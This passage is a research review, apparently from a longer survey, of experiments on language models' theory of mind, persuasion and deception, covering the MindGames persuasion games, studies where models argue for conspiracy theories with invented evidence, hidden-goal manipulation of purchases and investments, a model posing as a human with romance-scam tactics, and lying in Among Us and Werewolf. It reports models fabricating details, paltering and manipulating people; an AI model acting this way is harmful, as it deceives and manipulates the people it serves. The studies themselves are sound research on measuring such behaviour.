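| Target | Questions, o3 | Facts disclosed, o3 | Questions, humans | Facts disclosed, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned values | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Moore and colleagues then calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of the human targets but would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. Human persuaders succeeded with 34% of the human targets and would also have persuaded the program in 2% of games. In the revealed games, o3 would have persuaded the program in 17% of games and human persuaders in none. The third experiment gave a similar result. Across both kinds of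 game, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and would have persuaded the program 12% of the time, compared with 45% and 4% for human persuaders.

From this they argue that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, since o3 persuades people but can't win hidden games against the program, which require it. They conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. People can represent beliefs and wants as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them. They add that people seem to use the causal style only when they have to, since the human persuaders also asked few questions once their targets were human.

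### Why people were easier to persuade

A human target can do several things that the program can't, such as switching to be agreeable when the options are equally good for them. In such a tie, the program always keeps its first choice. The human targets also had instructions to listen to the other player when making their choice.

The targets don't seem to have been talked into bad choices. In the second experiment, they chose what the program would have chosen in 61% of games and something equally good in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, they chose something better for them than the program would have. This is possible because some games have a proposal that suits both players better than the target's first choice. In the worked example, A is worth 2 to the target and C is really worth only 1. But the targets rarely found the best proposal, and their bonuses averaged only nine cents.

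People also say what they want without being asked. A target who asks which plan is best for the environment shows the persuader a preference that the program would not have disclosed unprompted. This makes a hidden game more like a revealed one, and o3 is good at revealed games. Moore and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used such hints to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

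Finally, people respond to arguments that use details from outside the game. When a target in the third experiment asked how an ocean energy proposal would help marine life, o3 described the turbines' moorings and said that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. o3 invented these details, since the game specifies only whether a proposal increases or decreases each of three things. The program would have ignored them, but the target chose o3's proposal.

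In a conversation about school lunches, a target with assigned values preferred a plan because it gave students more choice. o3 responded to that reason by arguing that too much choice leads children to waste food and eat less healthily, and the target changed their mind. The experiments therefore show that o3 can persuade people with very few questions and without choosing its facts carefully, but they don't show that it can do so without using anything it learns about them.

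Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their own analysis doesn't support this. The explanation would fit the link between information density and persuasion in the large political experiments. But the number of facts disclosed had no detectable association with success in either experiment with human targets, and in the second, longer messages were associated with less success. However, o3's messages were about two and a half to three times as long as people's, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of the persuader being o3. The count of facts also covers only the nine in the game and leaves out details like the kelp beds, which a fact-checker would count as claims.

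### Exclusions and small samples

In both experiments with human targets, Moore and colleagues kept only the games in which the target's choice before any messages was the best one given their values and the facts they knew. This removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. They also excluded unfinished games, so the results in the table come from 184 and 146 games. The 94% figure represents 17 wins in 18 games.

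The rule makes sense when the values are assigned, because a target who chose wrongly at the start may have misunderstood the task. It is harder to justify when people use their own values, because the scoring treats everything a person likes as equally important. Someone who cares most about the oceans could sensibly choose a proposal that the scoring ranks second. The rule also removed 72 to 78% of o3's completed games in the third experiment but only 45 to 52% of the human persuaders'. The persuaders can't have caused this difference, because the targets chose before hearing from them. It is probably due to chance, as only 79 people took part across all roles.

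When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 still did better than human persuaders in the revealed games of both experiments, and it now also did significantly better in the hidden games of the third. But the gap between o3's hidden and revealed games in the third experiment, 43% versus 94%, was no longer significant, and the gap in the second never had been. The finding that o3 persuades people at least as well as ordinary participants do therefore looks fairly solid, unlike the finding that it does much better when it can see the targets' values. As in the political experiments, it is hard to show that information about human targets helps a persuader much.

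The comparison with chance is also misleading for human targets. Moore and colleagues compare every success rate in these experiments with 7.5%, the best that random disclosures could achieve against the program. A person who gave up their first choice and picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time. This is a demanding benchmark, since many people would have kept their first choice. But the human persuaders' success rates of 34 to 37% in three of the four conditions are close to it, as is o3's 43% (10 wins in 23 games). A control group that chatted about something else would have shown how often people change their minds anyway. Without one, the experiments can compare persuaders with each other but can't measure their persuasive effect.

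### Is o3's problem about minds?

The claim that o3 lacks planning theory of mind rests almost entirely on its hidden games against the program. The second experiment's calculation of what the program would have chosen can't support the claim, because human persuaders scored just as low on it, at 2%. That score can't mean that people are unable to choose facts strategically, because human persuaders had won 29% of their hidden games against the real program. They probably just didn't need to in the second experiment, and the same could be true of o3.

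To win a hidden game, a persuader must get information out of the target and work out which facts will change its choice. o3 was good at the second, since it won 65% of the revealed games. Moore and colleagues argue that a persuader can win those by association, matching the target's likes to the available facts. They may be right, but the persuader still has to work out how a change in the target's beliefs would change its choice, which is what causal theory of mind is supposed to provide. And if matching is enough in the revealed games, it is also enough in the hidden ones once the persuader has asked its questions, for both people and o3. The results therefore don't establish that people reason causally while o3 relies on association. The evidence better fits Moore and colleagues' more modest description, that o3 is good at working out which facts matter but bad at getting information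 out of the target.

Four variations of the hidden game in the 2025 study help locate the problem, although each model played only 20 games per variation. A hint that the persuader might ask about the target's preferences did not help. When o1-preview was given a complete example of a winning game beforehand, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When it had to pick its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures instead of writing freely, it won 80% of games, about the same as in the revealed games. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. The models without special reasoning training asked more questions in every variation but never won more often.

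So o1-preview could ask, calculate and disclose in the right order when given a menu of options, but it rarely did so unprompted. This matches one explanation that van Duijn and colleagues give for such failures, which is that a model has the ability but doesn't use it without a cue. But the menu also made the game easier by including an explanation of how the target breaks ties and removing the risk that GPT-4o would misread a message. Moore and colleagues don't report these variations for o3, so its failure may have a different cause.

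In the fourth variation, the persuader had to get a laboratory experiment approved by an automated screening system, and the instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Moore and colleagues report no improvement for o1-preview. If it had failed because it reasons badly about minds, a version without a mind might have been easier. It may instead have a more general tendency to act before gathering the necessary information. Moore and colleagues respond that asking the right questions is itself part of theory of mind, because it requires an accurate model of the other player. That is true of this game, but gathering information first doesn't always involve theory of mind, as when a good mechanic runs tests before replacing parts.

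Limited memory is a less likely explanation. It may well have held people back, but o3 had to handle the same facts in the revealed games and did well.

The program's unhelpfulness may matter more. Models learn mostly from text in which people cooperate by volunteering what is relevant and making their intentions clear. The program does neither, so it may be an unusually difficult partner for a language model. But people are used to cooperative partners too, and they still won far more of the hidden games than o3 did.

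A more direct test for causal theory of mind checks whether a model's judgements about beliefs, wants and actions fit together. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not that model resembles a human one, and found that it does not. However, GPT-4o is an older model without o3's training in reasoning, and it did poorly even in the revealed games of MindGames.

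### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of MindGames with a model newer than o3, or a reply to either paper. A failure found only in models from 2024 and early 2025 may not occur in newer ones. (NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* is an unrelated competition for AI agents that play hidden-role and coordination games.)

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. The model moves people and objects between rooms, rather than talking to a target, so that certain characters end up with certain beliefs. If the goal is for Liam to wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, the model could bring both of them there, send Liam away and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or concern what one character believes about another's beliefs.

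GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that involved false beliefs. It was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop interface. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believes what, so a model's answers can be compared with its actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks, far more than it could complete by acting. GPT-5 got 77% of the stories right, about the same as its score for acting, so it did not show the familiar gap between answering questions about minds and acting on the answers in this setting. In 74 of the 440 tasks, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but failed the questions about them.

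These results don't show that GPT-5 would win hidden games of MindGames, because the characters go wherever the model sends them, they have no wants that matter, and the model knows from the start what they have seen. As in a revealed game, the model only has to work out which actions will produce the right beliefs, and o3 could already do something similar. Slater and colleagues also warn that models may be using shortcuts. The setting should make no difference to someone reasoning about beliefs, but the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

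### Functional theory of mind with a partner who must be questioned

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward lost compared with the best response to a partner. The best strategy always wins against the MindGames program, so if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, average regret is the share of games lost. o3's average regret is about 0.95 in the hidden games and 0.35 in the revealed ones, compared with 0.71 and 0.78 for people.

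By this measure, o3 fails at functional theory of mind in the hidden games, but for a different reason than the early models failed at Rock, Paper, Scissors. Llama-3 70B played badly even when it was told its partner's next move. o3 used information about its target well when it had it, but failed to obtain it when it had to ask. A Rock, Paper, Scissors partner shows its habits with every move, whatever the model does. The program reveals almost nothing about its values unless the persuader asks, so a model could adapt well to the Rock, Paper, Scissors partner and fail completely with the program.

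Regret also depends on the partner. A high score against a program that never volunteers information doesn't imply a high score against people, who do. Nobody can calculate o3's regret in the experiments with human targets, because nobody knows how often a perfect persuader would have succeeded.

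## Experiments in which models mislead people in conversation

A persuader wins MindGames by holding back some of the facts, and o3 also made up details when its targets were people. But Moore and colleagues weren't trying to measure deception. Other researchers have told models to mislead people, allowed them to, or rewarded them for it, then measured how much the models influenced those people.

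The instructions given to a model affect what such an experiment reveals about it. Deception is instructed if the instructions call for it or permit it, and unprompted if the model misleads someone when nothing in its instructions suggests it. Instructed deception shows what a model can do for a person who wants to deceive others. It reveals much less about the model's own tendencies, although it is informative when one model refuses instructions that others follow. Many experiments are harder to classify because the researchers give the model a hidden goal and let it choose how to pursue it.

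### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about and could take part only if they rated their confidence that it was true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated it again after the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

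The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o retrained to refuse almost no requests. Its instructions were to make the most compelling case it could, and it was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. The second experiment, with 814 people, used ordinary GPT-4o with the same instructions. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and it changed people's beliefs by about as much as in the first experiment.

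None of the experiments had a control group that received no persuasion. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups is still a real effect, because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other. It is less certain how much each side contributed to the gap. For this, Costello and colleagues rely on earlier, similar experiments, in which people who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs.

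In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the averages don't show.

A correction reversed the effect. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second model that rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and ended at 10%. But this correction came immediately, revealed the deception and answered the claims each person had heard, which rarely happens when people are deceived outside an experiment.

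People were also less willing to repeat the theories than to believe them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the share who would publicly post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When they argued for it, the largest increase for any model was 8.8 points, which could be due to chance.

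### Requiring the truth, and a model that mostly refused

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The case against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before, but the case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was meant to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose 64% as much as it had when GPT-4o could invent evidence. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in persuasiveness largely to the conversations in which GPT-4o did not comply, but judging by these figures, weaker arguments seem to account for about half of it.

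GPT-4o could therefore mislead people with mostly accurate claims. This is called paltering, and it is what the car seller does by mentioning last month's service but not the crack. GPT-4o seems to have paltered often even when it was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not much less than the average.

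The fourth experiment compared four newer models and had 1,272 participants. The table shows the results of all four experiments when the models were told to argue for the theory. A model with web access judged which claims were false.

| Model | Allowed to invent evidence | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | Yes | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 22.8% | +11.9 |
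| GPT-4o | No | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief less than Claude did. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little by itself. But it is consistent with the large political experiments, where telling Llama to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

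GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. This is the best evidence from these experiments about the models' own tendencies, because all four had the same instructions and only GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed them. It also shows that a developer can train a capable model to resist such instructions. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

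### Manipulative language and how far people move

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's use of manipulative language separately from whether the model changed people's minds, since either may occur without the other. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements.

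Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a risky fund. For one group, it had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For another, it received the goal without the cues, along with an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to a model. The results therefore measure the model's effect relative to one-sided reading material rather than to no persuasion.

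A second model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, blaming an out-group, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, it found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how people's views changed and whether people then acted on them, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched to the side the model or cards favoured.

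| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to, but it did not persuade detectably more people. On supplements, however, the instruction to manipulate clearly helped. Without it, Gemini did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, and the cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues caused the improvement on supplements.

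People's actions changed less than their views. The model did not detectably increase donations on the policy topics or spending on supplements. But more people staked their bonus on their investment choice after talking to it (60 to 62%, compared with 52% for the cards).

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether particular cues predicted success in individual conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. The cues may not have caused these differences; for example, a model may appeal to guilt when a person is already resisting. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the model that detected cues was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

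### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a stronger incentive to mislead. Their 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist. The researchers told GPT-4o it would earn 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second version also had a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The control group talked to a neutral version instructed to help.

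With either manipulative version, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the purchase decisions and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral version, they did so in 28% or 36% of the purchase decisions (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of the emotional ones. The list of strategies had no detectable effect on how often people switched. In the purchase situations, it may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive with the list, compared with 13.2% with the other manipulative version.

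Both manipulative versions had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and all three versions had the results of the participant's personality test, so the experiment can't show whether theory of mind or personal data helped. The participants also played a customer whose needs Sabour and colleagues had written and included in GPT-4o's prompt, and a bad choice had no consequences for the participants.

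*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a Kindle catalogue. A fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. One chatbot displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and another was instructed to nudge people towards them. Persuasion changed which books people chose, but did not detectably change how many later preferred their book to a dollar. People deceived in this way may thus still be content with what they chose.

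*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that people's views moved by an average of 15.7 points in conversations with GPT-4o, which had detailed personal data and, in some conditions, a hidden incentive. This average ignores direction, so it includes shifts away from the view the model was promoting and isn't comparable to the persuasive effects in other experiments.

### Fabricated statistics combined with personal data

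Invented evidence might persuade people more effectively if the model has information about them. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested this with 33 people, who each had four debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two arguments, one by a person and one by the model. Participants defended their own opinions on topics such as space tourism and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after.

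| Format | Share who moved towards the persuader | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no special instructions | 43% | 0.78 |
| Debate with fabricated statistics | 44% | 0.82 |
| Debate with personal data | 34% | 0.48 |
| Debate with both | 51% | 1.15 |
| Argument written by a person | 32% | 0.83 |
| Argument written by the model | 46% | 0.72 |

Timm and colleagues suggest that the fabricated statistics were often poorly suited to the participant when the model had no personal data. In one debate, a participant wanted companies to report more about their effects on the climate, and the model objected with made-up figures for what this would cost them. Someone who supports such rules is unlikely to be moved by sympathy for corporations. With personal data alone, the model spent much of each reply restating the participant's views.

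If this explanation is right, knowing what people care about helps a model persuade them even when it lies. But the shares in the table have margins of error of about 17 percentage points, so the combined version may be no better than the others. It was also the only version that divided the work among copies of the model. One suggested how to approach the participant, another devised statistics to fit, and a third wrote the reply. This extra planning could have helped even without personal data or lies.

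### A model posing as a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system lied about being human. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed not to reveal that it was an AI. Both followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had taken from romance scams. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the AI partner more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner.

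The requests differed in that the model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners also chatted as part of their regular job, while the model could always respond attentively, and volunteers sent it at least 70% of their messages. No volunteers knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lie contributed to their trust.

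### What models do when nobody asks

In all these experiments, the instructions gave the model a side to promote or something to hide. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, instead looked for persuasion in replies to ordinary requests for advice and information. They took questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and had a model play the user in conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. At least one of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in all but three of the 7,657 replies they analysed, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

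These figures partly reflect ordinary explanation, because the list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, which 68.9% of the models' replies did. Threats appeared only in the human comments, which also appealed to negative emotions more often. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were false or changed anyone's mind, so the audit is not evidence of unprompted deception.

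The study provides some evidence about how models adapt. Its simulated users responded in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or telling a story. The models' techniques changed little with the user's style and much more with the topic. For example, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall.

Two other results suggest that models rarely manipulate people when they have no reason to. Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations with simulated users. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a simulated user who doubted a claim. Without instructions to persuade, the model never argued for the clearly harmful claims. Altering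 its internal activity to make it more "evil" or sycophantic hardly changed how often it tried to persuade on any topic. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the leading ones, and in some reports from real use, more capable systems deceived people without being told to.

Even an unprompted falsehood may not be a deliberate lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. It can be hard to tell whether a model is misleading someone, playing a character or treating the falsehood as true.

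### Does misleading someone require tracking their beliefs?

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that it traces to the 1983 paper that introduced the Maxi test. To deceive someone on purpose, you must plan for them to end up with a false belief, so you must understand that other people can have false beliefs.

The argument is less convincing when a model is following instructions, because someone else has already chosen the false belief. When GPT-4o argued that planes spray mind-controlling chemicals, it needed to write a convincing case, much as it would for a true claim. It did not have to work out that deceiving the person would be useful, or even represent the person's resulting belief as false.

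Choosing when to lie does not require a model of the target either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) calls deception strategic if it depends on instructions or rewards, unlike errors that models make whatever their incentives. By that definition, GPT-4o's deception in the conspiracy experiments was strategic. When it was allowed to invent evidence, 22.8% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. When it had to be accurate, the first figure fell to 5.9%. These differences show that GPT-4o responded to its task and to the available evidence, which it could do without considering what the listener believed.

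The experiments with people provide little evidence that successful deception depended on the model tracking its target. The conspiracy experiments come closest to showing that a fluent argument is enough to persuade people. Participants wrote only about 120 words each, while the models wrote between 820 and 2,580 on average. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether toward or away from the theory, but participants' politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. But each conversation began with the participant's own description of the theory, so the models could respond to that person's version of it. Costello and colleagues did not test a model without that description.

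A better test is to change what the listener knows and see whether the model still prefers to mislead them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) did this with two families of open models in a guessing game and a stock-trading task. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from the proposed mechanism, but in other cases, changing what the listener knew changed the model's preference for deceiving them. The conspiracy experiments did not include this test, which would have required participants who already knew that the model's evidence was false.

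## Lying and lie detection in hidden-role games

Players in a hidden-role game may be able to check a lie against what they saw, such as where the liar was a minute ago, whereas someone who hears a made-up statistic from a chatbot usually can't check it on the spot. Because each player has seen something different, a lie that fools one can expose the liar to another. These games therefore seem well suited to testing whether models fit their lies to what particular listeners know. However, most experiments have measured who wins, and a player with a secret role can win without fooling anyone.

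### How the games work

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, every player has a secret role. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and one villager, the seer, can check another player's role. Each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win when they have expelled every werewolf, and the werewolves win when they make up at least half the surviving players. Among Us is a similar game set on a spaceship. Crewmates do tasks in different rooms, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. When someone reports a body, the players meet, discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor.

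A secret player has to keep track of what the others know, tell a false story that fits it, stick to that story in later meetings, turn suspicion on someone else and survive the vote. Suppose that Red, an impostor, sees Green go into Medbay, then passes Blue in Storage, enters Electrical next door and kills Pink. Blue finds the body and calls a meeting. Red could offer any of these alibis:

| Red's claim | Who knows that it is false |
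|---|---|
| "I was in Medbay." | Green, who was there |
| "I was in the Cafeteria the whole time." | Blue, who saw Red in Storage |
| "I went through Storage to Navigation." | Nobody, as far as Red knows |

Only the third alibi is safe, and Red can find it only by considering what Green and Blue saw. Red can then add that Blue was right outside Electrical, which is true but misleads the others about who the killer is.

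Even this doesn't clearly require a model of anyone's mind, since a list of who was where would rule out the first two alibis. A richer model becomes useful when players' beliefs depend on more than what they saw. For example, if another player, Yellow, trusts Blue completely, accusing Blue may backfire.

### What win rates hide

Early experiments with hidden-role games counted wins. In O'Gara's 2023 game Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 escaped being caught more often than killers played by smaller models, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. *Lies We Can See* (2026) attributes this mainly to more persuasive discussion rather than different actions. AvalonBench (2023) tested models on Avalon, a game in which a secret minority sabotages team missions, and found weaknesses in their reasoning over many turns. In Werewolf Arena (2024), where models bid for the chance to speak,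 some models were better at persuasion and others at deduction. But Werewolf Arena recorded only wins and eliminations, as Agarwal, Rana and colleagues point out in *WOLF* (2025), so nobody could tell which statements were lies or whether other players had detected the lies.

A player can also win without deceiving anyone. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) gives the example of an impostor who hides until time runs out. Likewise, a crewmate can vote for the right person on a whim, without having detected anything.

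The rules of the game also affect who wins. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the open model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us. The impostors won more often than the crewmates overall, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors. Because all the players were the same model, this advantage reflects the game at least as much as any skill at lying.

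### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, played by randomly chosen models. They gave each model separate ratings for its games as an impostor and as a crewmate.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Every model starts at 1500. Before each game, the system calculates an impostor's expected chance of winning from its own rating $R_i$ and the crewmates' average rating $R_c$, and afterwards it updates the impostor's rating:

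$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + 32\,(S - E_i)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1500 that faces crewmates averaging 1600 has a predicted 0.36 chance of winning. Winning raises its rating by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points, and losing lowers it by 11.5. Beating strong opponents therefore raises a rating more than beating weak ones, whereas a plain win rate counts all wins equally.

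Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but they were no better at detecting deception than smaller models without reasoning training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

The design may have produced part of this difference. A model was one of two impostors but only one of five crewmates, so its skill affected the result less when it was a crewmate. Detection ratings would therefore vary less, even if the models differed as much in detecting as in deceiving.

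It is also unclear how much the deception rating has to do with deception. Mirakhor tested this with AmongUs-X, a version of the game in which researchers ask every player, before and after each discussion, how likely each other player is to be an impostor. Detection can then be scored directly, as a player's average error about the others:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(b_i(j) - y_j\big)^2$$

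where $n$ is the number of players, $b_i(j)$ is player $i$'s estimate that $j$ is an impostor, and $y_j$ is 1 if that is true and 0 if not. With one impostor among four other players, someone who gives each of them a 25% chance has an error of 0.19. Someone who gives the real impostor 70% and the others 10% each has an error of 0.03. The score for deception depends on how an impostor changes the other players' beliefs.

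The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Ratings based on wins correlated at 0.81 with detection for crewmates but only 0.22 with deception for impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated more strongly with staying alive (0.47). A rating like Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's therefore measures detection reasonably well but lying poorly.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso stress that they gave the models only the rules, without examples of deception, and that the models worked out for themselves that they should deceive. That shows some strategic ability, but an impostor who answers every question honestly will lose, so the rules make the need to deceive about as clear as an instruction would. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would lie unprompted.

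### A smaller game with three separate skills

In a full game of Werewolf, it is hard to tell whose skill or mistake decided the result. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The game has one night, when the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The detective has to reveal the truth, the mafioso has to deny it, and the remaining villager has to decide whom to believe.

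Costa and Vicente model the probability $p$ that the mafioso wins as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d)$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing and $v$ is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the two speakers are equally convincing or the villager is insensitive, the result is a coin toss. Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations. When Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to some combinations and predicted the rest, its error was 76.6% smaller than that of always predicting 50%.

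The quantity $v$, called detection, isn't quite the ability to spot a lie. If the mafioso is the more convincing speaker, a higher $v$ makes the villager more likely to vote for the wrong person.

As villagers, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. In one published game, the detective immediately announces that she has investigated Bob and he is the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, writes that it is leaning towards believing her, then votes to arrest her. This is only one game, but it looks like the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, since the model judged the other players correctly but didn't act on that judgment.

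Many of the mafioso's wins probably had little to do with how well it lied. As detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, whereas GPT-5 Mini revealed it in the first round 99.8% of the time. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. When accused, mafiosi nearly always accused the detective in return. Some did this more convincingly than others, but the strategy required no knowledge of the particular villager they had to persuade.

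### Labels on single statements

Agarwal and colleagues tried to find out which statements were lies and which lies the other players noticed. In 100 games of Werewolf, a model labelled each of its own statements as honest or deceptive, and the other players privately judged each one. The labels for deceptive statements distinguish between leaving out information, distorting it, changing the subject and making things up.

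The headline result is that players were right 71 to 73% of the time when they called a statement deceptive. Random accusations would have been right about as often, because 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements in the published counts (72%) concern statements that the speakers had labelled deceptive. Players also missed many deceptive statements, and their reported overall accuracy of 52% was lower than they would have achieved by calling every statement deceptive.

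The models' labels for their own statements are doubtful. Werewolves labelled 76% of their statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 71% of theirs the same way. The models may have counted any caution or omission as deception. The abstract gives a lower rate for werewolves, with deception in 31% of turns, and a total of more than 7,000 statements, while the table of roles covers 324.

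The other players flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of statements labelled honest and 40.1% of fabrications, so the results don't support the conclusion that outright lies are caught more often than subtle deception. There were only 28 fabrications, so the safest conclusion is that the players could hardly tell the types apart.

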